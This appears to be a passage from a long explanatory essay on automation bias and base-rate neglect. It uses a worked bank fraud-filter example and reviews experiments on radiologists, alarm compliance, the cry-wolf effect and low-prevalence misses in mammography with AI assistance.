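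But this framework stretches the idea of a base rate. In 2025, Mikhaylova and colleagues knew of only one experiment in which an interface prompted users for the probability of a hypothesis, the one by Agudo and colleagues. In that experiment, 150 people in Spain judged how likely it was that defendants were guilty, with support from an AI system that was wrong. Each case came with seven witness statements that all pointed the same way. The participants' starting belief therefore came from evidence about that particular defendant, not from a figure for how often defendants are guilty. It seems odd to call it base-rate neglect when someone ignores seven witnesses and follows the AI, even though a Bayesian can include the witnesses' evidence in the prior.

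*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people follow a machine without consulting readily available evidence against it, from a strong form, in which they know about that evidence and follow the machine anyway. A clerk who acts on a fraud flag without opening the customer's file shows the weak form, even if she knows exactly how rare fraud is.

A bigger problem for the proposal is that, when the thing looked for is rare, base-rate neglect can explain why people believe false flags but not why they rely too much on the absence of a flag. Only about 0.01% of the bank's unflagged payments are fraudulent. A clerk who ignored the base rate would put the figure at about 9% and be far too suspicious of those payments. But automation bias also includes the opposite mistake of overlooking problems that a machine didn't flag.

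### Can a more accurate machine make the error worse?

Mikhaylova and colleagues also conclude from their framework that improving an AI system's accuracy may make over-reliance worse. The example of the bank's filter shows when this would be true. The table keeps the base rate at 0.1% and compares the correct answer with two clerks' answers. One clerk commits the inverse fallacy, and the other assumes a 50% chance of fraud before seeing the flag.

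| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct answer | Clerk who repeats the hit rate | Clerk who starts from 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 3.8% | 80% | 98% |
| 99% | 2% | 4.7% | 99% | 98% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 44% | 80% | 99.9% |

Raising the hit rate from 80% to 99% hardly changes the probability that a flag is correct. But the clerk who takes the hit rate as that probability becomes much more certain, and her error grows from 76 percentage points to 94, so the claim is right for her. The clerk who starts from 50:50 was already almost certain, and her error stays about the same.

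The claim fails if the engineers improve accuracy by reducing false alarms instead. When the false-alarm rate falls from 2% to 0.1%, the true probability moves much closer to what both clerks already believed.

Even when the error in belief grows, the bank may not be worse off. The filter with the higher hit rate catches about two more frauds in every 10,000 payments. If the clerk acts whenever she is more than 50% sure, she acts on every flag both before and after the improvement, so the bank only gains. The extra certainty can do harm if her threshold is between 80% and 99%. For example, she might telephone the customer when she is 80% sure but freeze the account when she is 99% sure.

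The 2022 experiment doesn't settle whether this happens. The radiologists' answers did not differ significantly between hit rates of 95% and 100%, but somebody who simply repeated the hit rate would have changed their answers by only 5 points after a positive result, which is easy to miss in such noisy data.

### When people give the machine too little weight

The largest of these experiments did not find the pattern that over-reliance would produce, in which people let the machine override their other evidence. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) paid 194 professional radiologists, and recruited another 33 from a Vietnamese hospital group, to diagnose chest X-rays from real patients. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI gave a probability for each condition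 instead of a simple flag. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists working alone. When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to those predictions, but their diagnoses did not improve on average. Assistance helped when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and it did harm when the prediction was uncertain.

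To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues adapted Grether's equation:

log odds with AI = *b* × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + *d* × log odds without AI

They estimated it from the 68 radiologists who had judged the same patients both with and without the AI. Some judged the same patient again after at least two weeks, and the others judged all the patients without the AI before seeing its predictions. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. With a weight of 0.26, a prediction that should multiply the odds by 45 multiplies them by only 2.7.

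The researchers call this automation neglect, which they define as giving the machine's evidence less weight than one's own (*b* smaller than *d*). They also found it with the two other models they tried, but *b* was 0.53 in one of them, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the cases where the AI made diagnoses worse to a second error, signal dependence neglect, which means treating the machine's evidence as independent of one's own when the two overlap. The overlap was large here because the radiologist and the AI used the same X-ray. Automation neglect can't explain the harm, because someone who gives good advice too little weight still moves in the right direction, but not far enough.

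A radiologist is checking a patient for a condition that 10% of patients have. She sees a shadow on the X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 50%, then learns that the AI's estimate is 40%. Taken alone, the AI's estimate is evidence of disease because it is well above 10%. If she treats it as an independent second opinion, she will raise her own estimate to 61%, even if she gives it a weight of only 0.26. But the AI's estimate is probably based on the same shadow, so its lower figure is a reason for her to go below 50%.

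The radiologists behaved much like this. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their estimates on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. In 22.5% of the readings, the AI's evidence pointed one way on its own and the opposite way given the radiologist's own reading. AI assistance made these estimates about 4 points worse on average.

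In theory, the harm from treating an AI's advice as independent when it isn't depends on how much the AI's information overlaps with the person's. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. If the overlap is small, the advice still helps. If it is moderate, advice from a strong AI improves the person's decisions, but advice from a weak one makes them worse. If the overlap is large enough, giving the person the advice is never the best option, because either the person or the AI would do better alone.

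Double-counting can also look like base-rate neglect. Suppose the bank's clerk knows how rare fraud is and exactly how good the filter is, so she starts from the correct 4.3%. She then sees that the payment is going to a strange foreign account, judges that this multiplies the odds of fraud by about 32, and arrives at 59%. If the foreign account was the only reason for the flag, she should have stayed at 4.3%. She gave the base rate its full weight and didn't overrate the filter, but she reached the same answer as the two clerks who made other mistakes.

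Whether these results refute the idea that over-reliance is base-rate neglect depends on what counts as the prior. In the interface that Mikhaylova and colleagues propose, the prior is whatever the user believed before seeing the AI's suggestion. By that definition, Agarwal and colleagues measured the weight people gave the prior. It was 0.88, which is close to full weight, so these radiologists did not set aside their own judgment in favour of the machine's.

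If the prior means how common the condition is, the experiment can measure almost none of the neglect, because the radiologists' estimates without AI already include whatever weight they gave the base rate. For example, if a condition affects 1% of patients and an X-ray multiplies the odds by 10, the correct answer is 9%, but a radiologist who gives the prior odds half their proper weight will say 50%. If she then gives that 50% its full weight when she sees the AI's prediction, her *d* is 1, and the equation doesn't detect that she neglected the base rate before seeing the prediction.

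To measure base-rate neglect in radiologists, researchers would need to vary how common the condition is and see whether the radiologists' answers change as much as they should. Von Felten and colleagues have studied a related question, how reliance on AI changes when one kind of case greatly outnumbers the other.

Researchers need to measure both errors because they can cancel each other out. Suppose the clerk gives the base rate a weight of 0.60, the pooled estimate from the experiments with balls and chips, and the flag a weight of 0.26, as the radiologists did with the AI. She will put the chance that a flagged payment is fraudulent at 4.1%, which is almost exactly right. Nobody has shown that one person combines these two weights, which come from very different tasks. But the bank would think such a clerk reasoned well until it moved her to the stream where 20% of payments are fraudulent.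 There she would put the chance at 54%, when the correct answer is 92%.

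## Does a vivid or fluent alert push the base rate out of mind?

A bank can show its clerk the same flag as a line of grey text in a list or as a red screen with a chime. It can also add a map showing that the customer's card was used in two countries within an hour, or a confidently worded paragraph from a language model about why the payment looks suspicious. If the map and the paragraph only repeat what the filter already took into account, a flagged payment still has a 4.3% chance of being fraudulent. But the more striking versions might make the clerk forget how rare fraud is.

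### Salience, vividness and fluency

Salience is how strongly an alert draws attention, through colour, sound or interruption. If the clerk looks at the flag first and decides before considering anything else, she leaves the prior out of her estimate, which lowers *a* in Grether's equation.

Vividness depends on content. Nisbett and Ross called information vivid if it is emotionally interesting, concrete, and close to the person in time, space or the senses. Blondé and Girandola (2016) adopt this definition in their review of the research, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*. A vivid picture of one payment could lower *a* through representativeness, because the extra detail makes the payment look more like a typical fraud. The picture is also easier to remember than a percentage, so it may come to mind when the base rate doesn't.

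Fluency is how easily a text reads. People may take that ease as a sign that the text is true, and confident wording may add to the effect. But this would mainly make the clerk overrate the filter, which raises *b* without changing *a*. Her answer would be too high even though she still took the base rate into account. Fluent text would lower *a* only if it also had some other effect, such as making her answer without stopping to think.

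(Colour can also carry real information. If the bank reserves red for its strongest flags, a clerk who worries more about the red ones is reasoning correctly.)

### Do concrete cases outweigh statistics?

The idea that vivid cases displace statistics comes in large part from a 1975 experiment by Nisbett and Borgida. They told students about an earlier study in which people heard a stranger apparently having a seizure. Most of those people had not gone to help at once, but only some of the students were told this. The students then watched short interviews with two people from the study, who seemed nice, and guessed what each had done. Whether or not they knew the overall results, students guessed that both had rushed to help. Other students were told only that these two people had not helped, and they correctly inferred that most of the others hadn't either.

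In *Popular induction*, a chapter first published in the 1970s, Nisbett, Borgida and colleagues (2013) proposed that this failure and Kahneman and Tversky's results on base rates both arise because concrete information has more impact than abstract information.

The experiment shows people ignoring a statistic, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of vividness, because a filmed interview differs from a percentage in many other ways. To isolate vividness, the researchers would have had to show some students a dull version of the same interview. Kahneman and Tversky's results suggest that a dull version might have had the same effect, since people in their study ignored the base rate even when given a dull, deliberately uninformative description of a man.

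Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and concluded that the vividness effect was "weak if existent at all". Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, also reported that vividness often has no effect on people's attitudes, and that it can make them either more or less favourable. On their account, the direction depends on whether the vivid information is itself favourable. However, *Beyond the obvious*, a paper on decision making, cites several experiments as showing that vivid information carries disproportionate weight.

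Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. On average, vivid messages moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. An effect of 0.31 means the average person who saw the vivid message ended up more favourable than about 62% of those who saw the dull one. Without outliers, the effects shrank to 0.17 and 0.22. Even these may be too large, because Blondé and Girandola had to leave out studies that reported a non-significant result without giving the means.

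Vividness probably affects persuasion, but the effect is small and varies a lot from study to study. The participants judged things like products and health advice, which have no prior probability and no correct answer, so nobody could tell whether they had neglected a base rate.

In one experiment that Blondé and Girandola describe, vivid information affected judgment only after a delay. A clerk usually has to decide about a flag straight away. If vividness works mainly through memory, it may affect that decision less than it affects her later impression of how often flagged payments turn out to be fraudulent.

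### The same numbers in different words

The best evidence that presentation can change how people use a base rate comes from experiments that kept the numbers fixed. In *How People Use Statistics*, Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025) gave one group a problem about balls and urns and another a problem about taxicabs. In both, the base rate was 25% and the evidence was 80% reliable, so the correct answer was 57%. With the urns, answers clustered at 25%, 50% and 80%. With the cabs, many more people answered about 80%, and almost nobody answered 50%.

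Kopp found the same contrast in his 1988 experiment, but Bordalo and colleagues went further by changing only the wording of the urn problem. They called the containers the Green Jar and the Blue Jar, and instead of describing what was in each one, they said that the marble matched the colour of its jar about 80% of the time. With this wording, more people attended to the match and answered 80%. According to the researchers, such changes in emphasis account for almost all of the difference between answers to the urn and cab problems.

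The researchers also asked people what they had considered. Those who mentioned only the choice of urn were about 42 percentage points more likely than others to give the base rate as their answer, and those who mentioned only the colour or the match were about 41 points more likely to answer with the reliability of the evidence. People reported this after answering, so some may have been justifying a number they had already chosen. That problem doesn't affect the comparison between wordings, because the researchers chose the wording.

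Because people's answers bunch together, an average *a* of 0.5 may not describe any individual clerk. In each version of the problem, between 68% and 78% of people gave the base rate, the reliability of the evidence, 50%, or something close to the correct answer, and few landed in between. Suppose half of the bank's clerks say that a flagged payment has a 0.1% chance of being fraudulent and the other half say 90%, for an average of 45%. If a red banner moves one clerk in ten from the low answer to the high one, the average rises to 54%, although nine in ten clerks haven't changed their answers.

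Making the evidence stronger had a similar effect to making it more prominent. In another urn problem, Bordalo and colleagues kept the base rate at 15% and raised the reliability of the evidence from 70% to 90%, and more people neglected the base rate. The correct answer also rose, from 29% to 61%, so anyone who simply repeated the reliability was wrong by 29 points instead of 41. If this carries over to alerts, a 99% hit rate printed in large type might lead people to neglect the base rate as much as a siren would.

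It is uncertain whether this result carries over. The participants read the base rate moments before they answered, but a clerk whose screen shows only the flag has to recall it, and could easily fail to even if the alert is dull. The researchers also compared the wordings at only one base rate, 25%. The cluster of answers at 80% suggests that people ignored the base rate, but the experiment didn't test whether those same people would have changed their answers if the base rate had been different.

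### Does easy reading make a claim seem true?

Evidence that fluency affects belief predates language models. In 1999, Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People were somewhat more likely to judge the readable statements true. Most readers know nothing about Osorno and have little else to judge the statement by. The effect might well be smaller for a clerk who has a case file to check.

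The evidence that easy-to-read text stops people from thinking is weaker. In a well-known experiment, people solved more trick math questions when the font was hard to read, perhaps because the difficulty made them slow down. In 2015, Meyer and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect on how many questions people solved. A bank therefore has little reason to expect that a hard-to-read font would make staff consider the base rate.

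Language models write fluently at any length. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers to factual questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when they didn't accompany more accurate answers. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's own uncertainty, people's confidence matched the answers' accuracy more closely.

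That result is relevant to fraud alerts with written explanations, but it concerns how much people trust the evidence, and the participants were given no base rate to neglect. A long explanation could also lead a clerk to count the same evidence twice. If she treats the explanation as a second flag when it only restates the first, she will multiply the odds of fraud by 45 twice and estimate the chance of fraud at 67%.

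### Outlines, heat maps and explanations

A display that points to the suspicious part of an image makes the flag more vivid, but it also shows the reader where to check. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested such a display in a small pilot study, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They worked alone in the first session. In the other three, they saw a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal", supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the verdicts themselves and made 12 of them wrong, labeling 4 patients with cancer "normal" and 8 healthy patients "abnormal".

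In the last session, a box surrounded the suspicious region whenever the verdict was "abnormal". The researchers also varied whether they told the radiologists that the AI's verdict would stay on record. These are the error rates for the 12 patients about whom the AI was wrong:

| Session | Cancers missed | Healthy patients sent for a scan |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI, no box, verdict kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
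| AI, no box, verdict deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI with box, verdict kept | 20.7% | 80.5% |

If a more vivid flag made people overlook other considerations, the box should have led them to send more healthy patients for scans. They sent slightly fewer, although the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). Bernstein and colleagues list a fall in both kinds of error among their key points, but only the fall in missed cancers was statistically significant (p = 0.04).

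That fall is odd because it happened on images without boxes. The AI had called those patients normal, so it had nothing to outline. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on other images and left them more energy to search these. They may be right, but the session with boxes always came last, so practice could also explain the fall. The analysis also covered only five radiologists and four cancers that the AI missed, so the improvement amounts to two or three readings out of 20.

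The study couldn't have detected base-rate neglect because half of the X-rays showed cancer, and ignoring the prior odds makes no difference when they are even. The radiologists didn't know the proportion, and the researchers never changed it or asked for a probability instead of a decision. Deleting the verdict didn't change how the flag looked, but it reduced needless scans as much as the box did, presumably because radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI on the record.

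Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's output, have had similarly modest effects. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians diagnosed hospital patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. That difference could be due to chance, so the heat maps had no clear effect on how much the AI misled clinicians.

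In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, then showed them an AI's answer and let them change their minds. About half also saw which features of the car had pushed the AI towards its answer. The researchers had tampered with the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time. On average, people switched from a correct answer to a wrong one about once in the 12 tasks, and from a wrong answer to a correct one 0.6 times.

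Matschak and colleagues found that explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found the AI transparent were less likely to follow its wrong advice, other things being equal (a coefficient of −0.26). But they also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with following wrong advice more often (0.43 together). The net effect was 0.17 toward following wrong advice.

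That figure describes people who *felt* that the AI was transparent. Showing them explanations had a much weaker effect. Explanations raised perceived transparency by only 0.19, so the net harm through this route is about 0.19 × 0.17, or 0.03. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, which could be due to chance in a sample of 200. Participants also rated the AI after finishing the tasks, so some of them may have called it competent because they had already followed it.

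In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) similarly concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve their decisions. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could strengthen misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Getting people to put more effort into checking did seem to help.

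### How to test the claim

None of these experiments varied both the form of a machine's alert and the base rate. The claim that a striking alert makes people neglect the base rate is therefore an inference from separate research on how people combine a prior with evidence and on how they respond to what machines show them. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, made a similar inference when they applied 20 biases from psychology to the rules that machines learn from data. They acknowledged that experiments on machine learning itself were still needed.

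The bank could run the missing experiment. It would randomly assign clerks to a plain alert or a vivid one, based on the same filter and containing the same facts, and ask them for the probability of fraud at several base rates. Suppose that clerks who see the plain alert have an *a* of 0.60 and weigh the flag correctly. Suppose also that the vivid alert raises their answer at the usual base rate from 42% to 74%. It could do this by lowering *a* to 0.40, or by making the filter seem about four times as strong as it is:

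| Base rate | Correct answer | Plain alert | Vivid alert lowers *a* | Vivid alert inflates the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.45% | 15% | 53% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 4.3% | 42% | 74% | 74% |
| 1% | 31% | 74% | 88% | 92% |

As with the two clerks who said 59%, we can tell the explanations apart only by changing the base rate. With the plain alert, making fraud ten times as common multiplies the clerks' odds by about 4. With the vivid alert, that factor drops to about 2.5 if the alert makes clerks give the base rate less weight, but stays at about 4 if it only makes the filter seem more reliable.

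The bank would have to test colour, pictures and prose separately, because it couldn't tell which one was responsible if an alert combined them. It should also look at each clerk's answers, not just the averages. If Bordalo and colleagues are right, a vivid alert won't change most clerks' answers, but a few clerks will switch from the base rate to the hit rate.

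## What do operators do after seeing many alerts?

Most people in the experiments described so far judged a few cases and never learned whether they were right. A bank clerk who works through flagged payments every day does find out, and after enough of them she will know that only about 4% are frauds. She can learn this by keeping count, without using Bayes' rule or knowing the base rate.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found that students could quickly learn how accurate an alarm system was. The students ran a simulated chemical plant in which the system checked containers of the finished product. During training, a buzzer sounded whenever they acted on a false alarm or let a bad container through. After 100 containers, they could usually estimate quite closely how many true alarms, false alarms and misses to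 expect per hundred.

Learning takes longer when true cases are rare. The clerk has more than a one-in-three chance of finding no fraud in her first 23 flags, and about a one-in-nine chance of finding none in her first 50. If she finds none, concludes that the flags are worthless and stops opening the flagged payments, she may never discover her mistake, because she won't find out that an unopened payment was fraudulent unless the customer complains. She learns even less about unflagged payments, because they are almost never frauds and opening them isn't her job.

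### How far should a flag move the criterion?

The clerk can also look at the customer's file before she decides. Signal detection theory, the standard account of how to tell real signals from noise, gives the strength of evidence she should require from the file before she acts. This is her decision criterion. She should act when

likelihood ratio of the file's evidence > odds against fraud × (cost of a needless action ÷ cost of a missed fraud)

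The table gives the criterion for the bank's usual stream of payments, assuming that the file contains something the filter hasn't already used.

| | Before any signal | After a flag | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors equally costly | 999 | 22 | 9,790 |
| A missed fraud costs 50 times as much | 20 | 0.44 | 196 |
| Both errors equally costly, clerk ignores the base rate | 1 | 0.02 | 9.8 |

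If missing a fraud costs the same as a needless action, the criterion equals the odds against fraud, so the clerk should use a far stricter criterion for unflagged payments than for flagged ones. If missing a fraud costs 50 times as much, her criterion after a flag falls below 1, so she should act unless the evidence in the file clearly favours innocence.

In every row, the criterion after silence is about 440 times the criterion after a flag. That ratio depends only on how good the filter is. A clerk who neglects the base rate can get the ratio right and still set both criteria far too low, whereas one who underrates the filter sets them too close together. (Costs complicate this. A clerk who knew the base rate but thought a missed fraud 999 times as bad as a needless action would behave exactly like the clerk in the bottom row.)

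In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) tested 80 students in Tel Aviv to measure how far people's criteria move. The students judged from the length of bars in a picture whether a product was faulty. Half the products were faulty. A red or green cue below the picture showed an automated system's verdict. Each colour was right 90% of the time for some students and 70% of the time for others. Half the students also learned after each decision whether they had been right.

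The criterion in this task is the bar length at which a student switches from accepting products to rejecting them. The researchers compared each student's criterion after each cue colour with that student's criterion without cues. The ideal shift is the natural logarithm of the cue's likelihood ratio, divided by *d′*, which measures how well the student can tell good products from faulty ones unaided. Here *d′* averaged 1.8, so a cue that is right 90% of the time (a likelihood ratio of 9) should move the criterion by 1.2.

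| System | Feedback on each decision | Shift after red | Shift after green | Ideal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | Yes | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Right 90% of the time | No | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Right 70% of the time | Yes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right 70% of the time | No | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Without feedback, students moved their criteria in the right direction, but with the better system they moved them only about half to two thirds as far as they should have. They behaved as if a red cue multiplied the odds of a fault by about 4 and a green cue divided them by about 3, when the right figure was 9 for both. With feedback, they came close to the ideal. All of the students had received feedback during 80 practice trials with the system, so early experience wasn't enough without continued feedback.

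In theory, students should shift slightly even in response to a weak cue, provided that its errors are unrelated to their own. Wiczorek and Meyer nevertheless think students should have ignored the 70% system because they were more accurate without it. The students did do worse with the weaker system than alone (a *d′* of 1.6 instead of 1.8), even though their average shift with feedback was about right. Perhaps some followed the cues too readily while others ignored them, which an average would hide.

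The researchers also asked the students how much they trusted the system. Students who trusted it more after practice relied more on green cues later (a correlation of 0.31), but their trust didn't predict how they responded to red ones. Feedback clearly changed what the students did, but it didn't raise their trust. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, describe similar mismatches in earlier research, including operators who said they trusted a system highly and then switched to manual control. A bank that wants to know how its clerks use the filter should look at their decisions, since a survey about trust could easily mislead it.

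The base rate was 50% throughout, so none of this tests base-rate neglect. But suppose a clerk who has learned that fraud is rare gives a flag about two thirds of its proper weight, as the students without feedback did with red cues. She will require evidence from the file that favors fraud by about 84 to 1, when 22 to 1 would be enough, and will miss some frauds as a result.

### Do people ignore alarms that are usually false?

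In the cry-wolf effect, people who have seen many false alarms respond slowly to later alarms or stop responding. Meyer introduced the terms "compliance", for acting as if a flag were true, and "reliance", for doing nothing because no alarm has sounded. People showing the cry-wolf effect have low compliance.

Manzey and colleagues summarise two 1995 experiments that measured how compliance with alarms depends on the percentage that are true. Getty and colleagues found that people mostly responded fast when at least 39% of the alarms were true, but markedly more slowly when only 25% were. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton used alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most of their participants roughly matched the percentage of alarms they answered to the percentage that were true. Only about 10% answered all of the alarms in the 75% group or none in the 25% group.

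Answering alarms at the rate they prove true is called probability matching, and it is a poor strategy when people cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are true and someone answers a quarter of them at random, they are right 62.5% of the time. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time. If misses are much worse than false alarms, the best policy may be to answer every alarm. Answering only some alarms is never the best choice unless answering all of them and ignoring all of them are equally good.

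People who match probabilities have learned how often the alarms are true but misuse that knowledge, so probability matching isn't base-rate neglect either.

Manzey and colleagues extended this work in four experiments with 256 students. Their alarm system always had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. They varied only the base rate of bad containers, from 5% to 81% across groups, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%. Students gained two points for each correct decision, lost two for each wrong one, and earned more points for mental arithmetic done at the same time.

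The system's likelihood ratio was 2, so a student who ignored the base rate would have thought every alarm 67% likely to be true and answered all of them, whichever group the student was in. In the first experiment, the group with 10% true alarms answered only about 16% of them by the second block of trials. The groups with 70% and 90% true alarms answered nearly all of theirs. The students were clearly responding to how often the alarms were true. But the researchers had shown them the system's actual record after the practice trials, so unlike people answering a written problem, they didn't have to work out the predictive value themselves.

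Students again used different strategies, which the averages don't show. Of the 35 students in the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored at least 90% of alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered practically every alarm. One of those three was in the group where 90% of alarms were false. Students who mixed their responses tended to answer somewhat more alarms than exact matching would require, answering 20% when 10% were true and 66% when half were. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students were reluctant to disregard an alarm altogether and compromised.

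The 16 students who ignored nearly every alarm showed a strong cry-wolf effect, but it would be wrong to call this a bias. Missing a true alarm and responding to a false one carried the same penalty, and the students had no other information to help them tell which alarms were true. So when fewer than half the alarms were true, ignoring them all produced the most correct decisions. It also left more time for the arithmetic. In a real chemical plant, where a miss could do far more harm than a false alarm, the same behaviour could be disastrous.

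### What if they can check?

In the second experiment, students could inspect a container before deciding. The check took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer, but students couldn't do arithmetic during it. The cry-wolf effect almost vanished. Checking was the most common response in every group except the one where 90% of alarms were true. Even in the group where 90% of alarms were false, nobody ignored nearly all of them. That group made the right decision after 98% of alarms. The group with 70% true alarms did so after only 82%, because its members more often acted without checking.

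Students were thus willing to run a 10% risk of reacting to a false alarm, but not a 10% risk of ignoring a true one, even though the two errors cost the same number of points. This probably lost them points overall. At the speed students did the arithmetic in the first experiment, eight seconds of it earned a little over one point. Checking an alarm that was 10% likely to be true gained only 0.4 points on average compared with ignoring it. At 30% the gain would have been 1.2 points, so there the check about paid for itself. (The students may simply have thought of a miss as worse than the pay scheme made it. They were supposed to be running a chemical plant, after all.)

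In a third experiment, making the check take about 14 seconds reduced checking only slightly. A fourth experiment gave students a third task to do at the same time, which had a much larger effect. Students with 10% true alarms ignored most of them, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. Those with 70% true alarms mostly acted on them immediately. Students with 30% true alarms still checked most of theirs, and checking was most defensible at that rate by the arithmetic above.

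So an easy and conclusive check largely prevents the cry-wolf effect, though a heavy workload can bring it back. This evidence comes from students clicking a button in a game, and real checks are seldom conclusive. But the result helps explain a field study that found no cry-wolf effect where many people expected one. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, analysed 495 warnings to air traffic controllers that two aircraft were getting too close. About 45% of the warnings were false. Control centres with more false warnings also had more warnings that controllers didn't act on, but the controllers showed no sign of ignoring true warnings or responding to them more slowly. Often they had changed an aircraft's course before the warning came.

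Controllers watch the same aircraft on their screens, so they can check a warning against what they see. In addition, more than half of the warnings were true, a much higher share than the one at which people slowed down in the experiment by Getty and colleagues. The study therefore gives little reassurance about a filter whose flags are right 4% of the time, or about the hospital wards and security teams where people speak of alert fatigue.

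### What happens when there is no flag?

Operators have to decide to ignore a flag, but they can rely on the absence of a flag without making a decision. In the first chemical plant experiment, students rarely intervened when the light was green, unless most green lights were wrong. Once they could check, they became much more suspicious. They checked almost no green lights when 98% were right, but about 40% when 93% were right. Adding the third task reduced that 40% to about 9%. People rely more on the absence of an alarm when they are busy, and they also ignore more alarms that are usually false.

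Students also distrusted a system's all-clears more than its equally reliable flags. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications on the verification*, Wiczorek and Meyer reported a 2016 experiment in which 72 students looked for the digit 3 in a blurry picture, helped by a system's verdict of "target" or "no target". The students could give up two points for a second look, and they did so more often after "no target", even when both verdicts were right 80% of the time.

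When the researchers described the task as cancer screening, people who saw frequent false alarms often looked again, whether or not the system had raised an alert. This suggests that false alarms can also make people doubt a system when it raises no alert. Manzey and colleagues found no such effect, but they hadn't designed their experiments to detect it.

These students had good reason to be suspicious, since at least a fifth of the "no target" verdicts were wrong. In most real screening, targets are so rare that a "no target" verdict is almost always right, and people get used to finding nothing. In an experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools without help from a machine, somewhat as baggage screeners look for weapons. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, a pattern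 called the low-prevalence effect.

Experts can also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2013, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted test mammograms into the ordinary work of a breast clinic, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a batch where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

The low-prevalence effect is almost the reverse of base-rate neglect. People who read that a disease is rare tend to give the figure too little weight, but people who have searched for a target and seldom found it become reluctant to report one. Wolfe later attributed the effect largely to a stricter criterion, because people in the experiments also made fewer false reports when targets were rare. Under signal detection theory, a stricter criterion is the right response to rare targets if misses and false alarms are equally harmful. Missing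 a cancer or a weapon is worse than a false alarm, so a criterion that keeps total errors low may be much too strict.

An automated system can add to this effect, because targets are even rarer among the cases it leaves unflagged than among all cases. A clerk who reviews payments that the bank's filter has passed has good reason to expect to find nothing.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) report how mammogram readers performed when AI software missed cancers. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without AI, then judged the same mammograms six weeks later with AI software that marked suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy women whom it wrongly flagged. For the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity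 (the share of these cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The full study appeared in *Radiology* on 14 July 2026.

False flags had no such effect. For the 14 healthy women whom the AI flagged, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these cases, in which the AI marked three regions with suspicion scores of 10 to 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something in the image when working alone, and only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured the readers, even though the study counted the case as a false flag.

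But both results would also appear if the readers had become less willing to recall anyone in the second round. That round always came last and always included the AI, so the design doesn't separate the two explanations. The 26 cancers that the AI flagged correctly offer a partial check, because readers who had become more reluctant overall should have missed more of those too.

The readers probably found fewer of the cancers that the AI missed mainly because they applied a stricter criterion for calling something cancer, rather than because they looked less carefully. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cancers, 0.44 instead of 0.47. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib and colleagues' view that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area. That may be part of the explanation, but a 6%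 drop in fixations seems too small to explain why readers found little more than half as many of these cancers.

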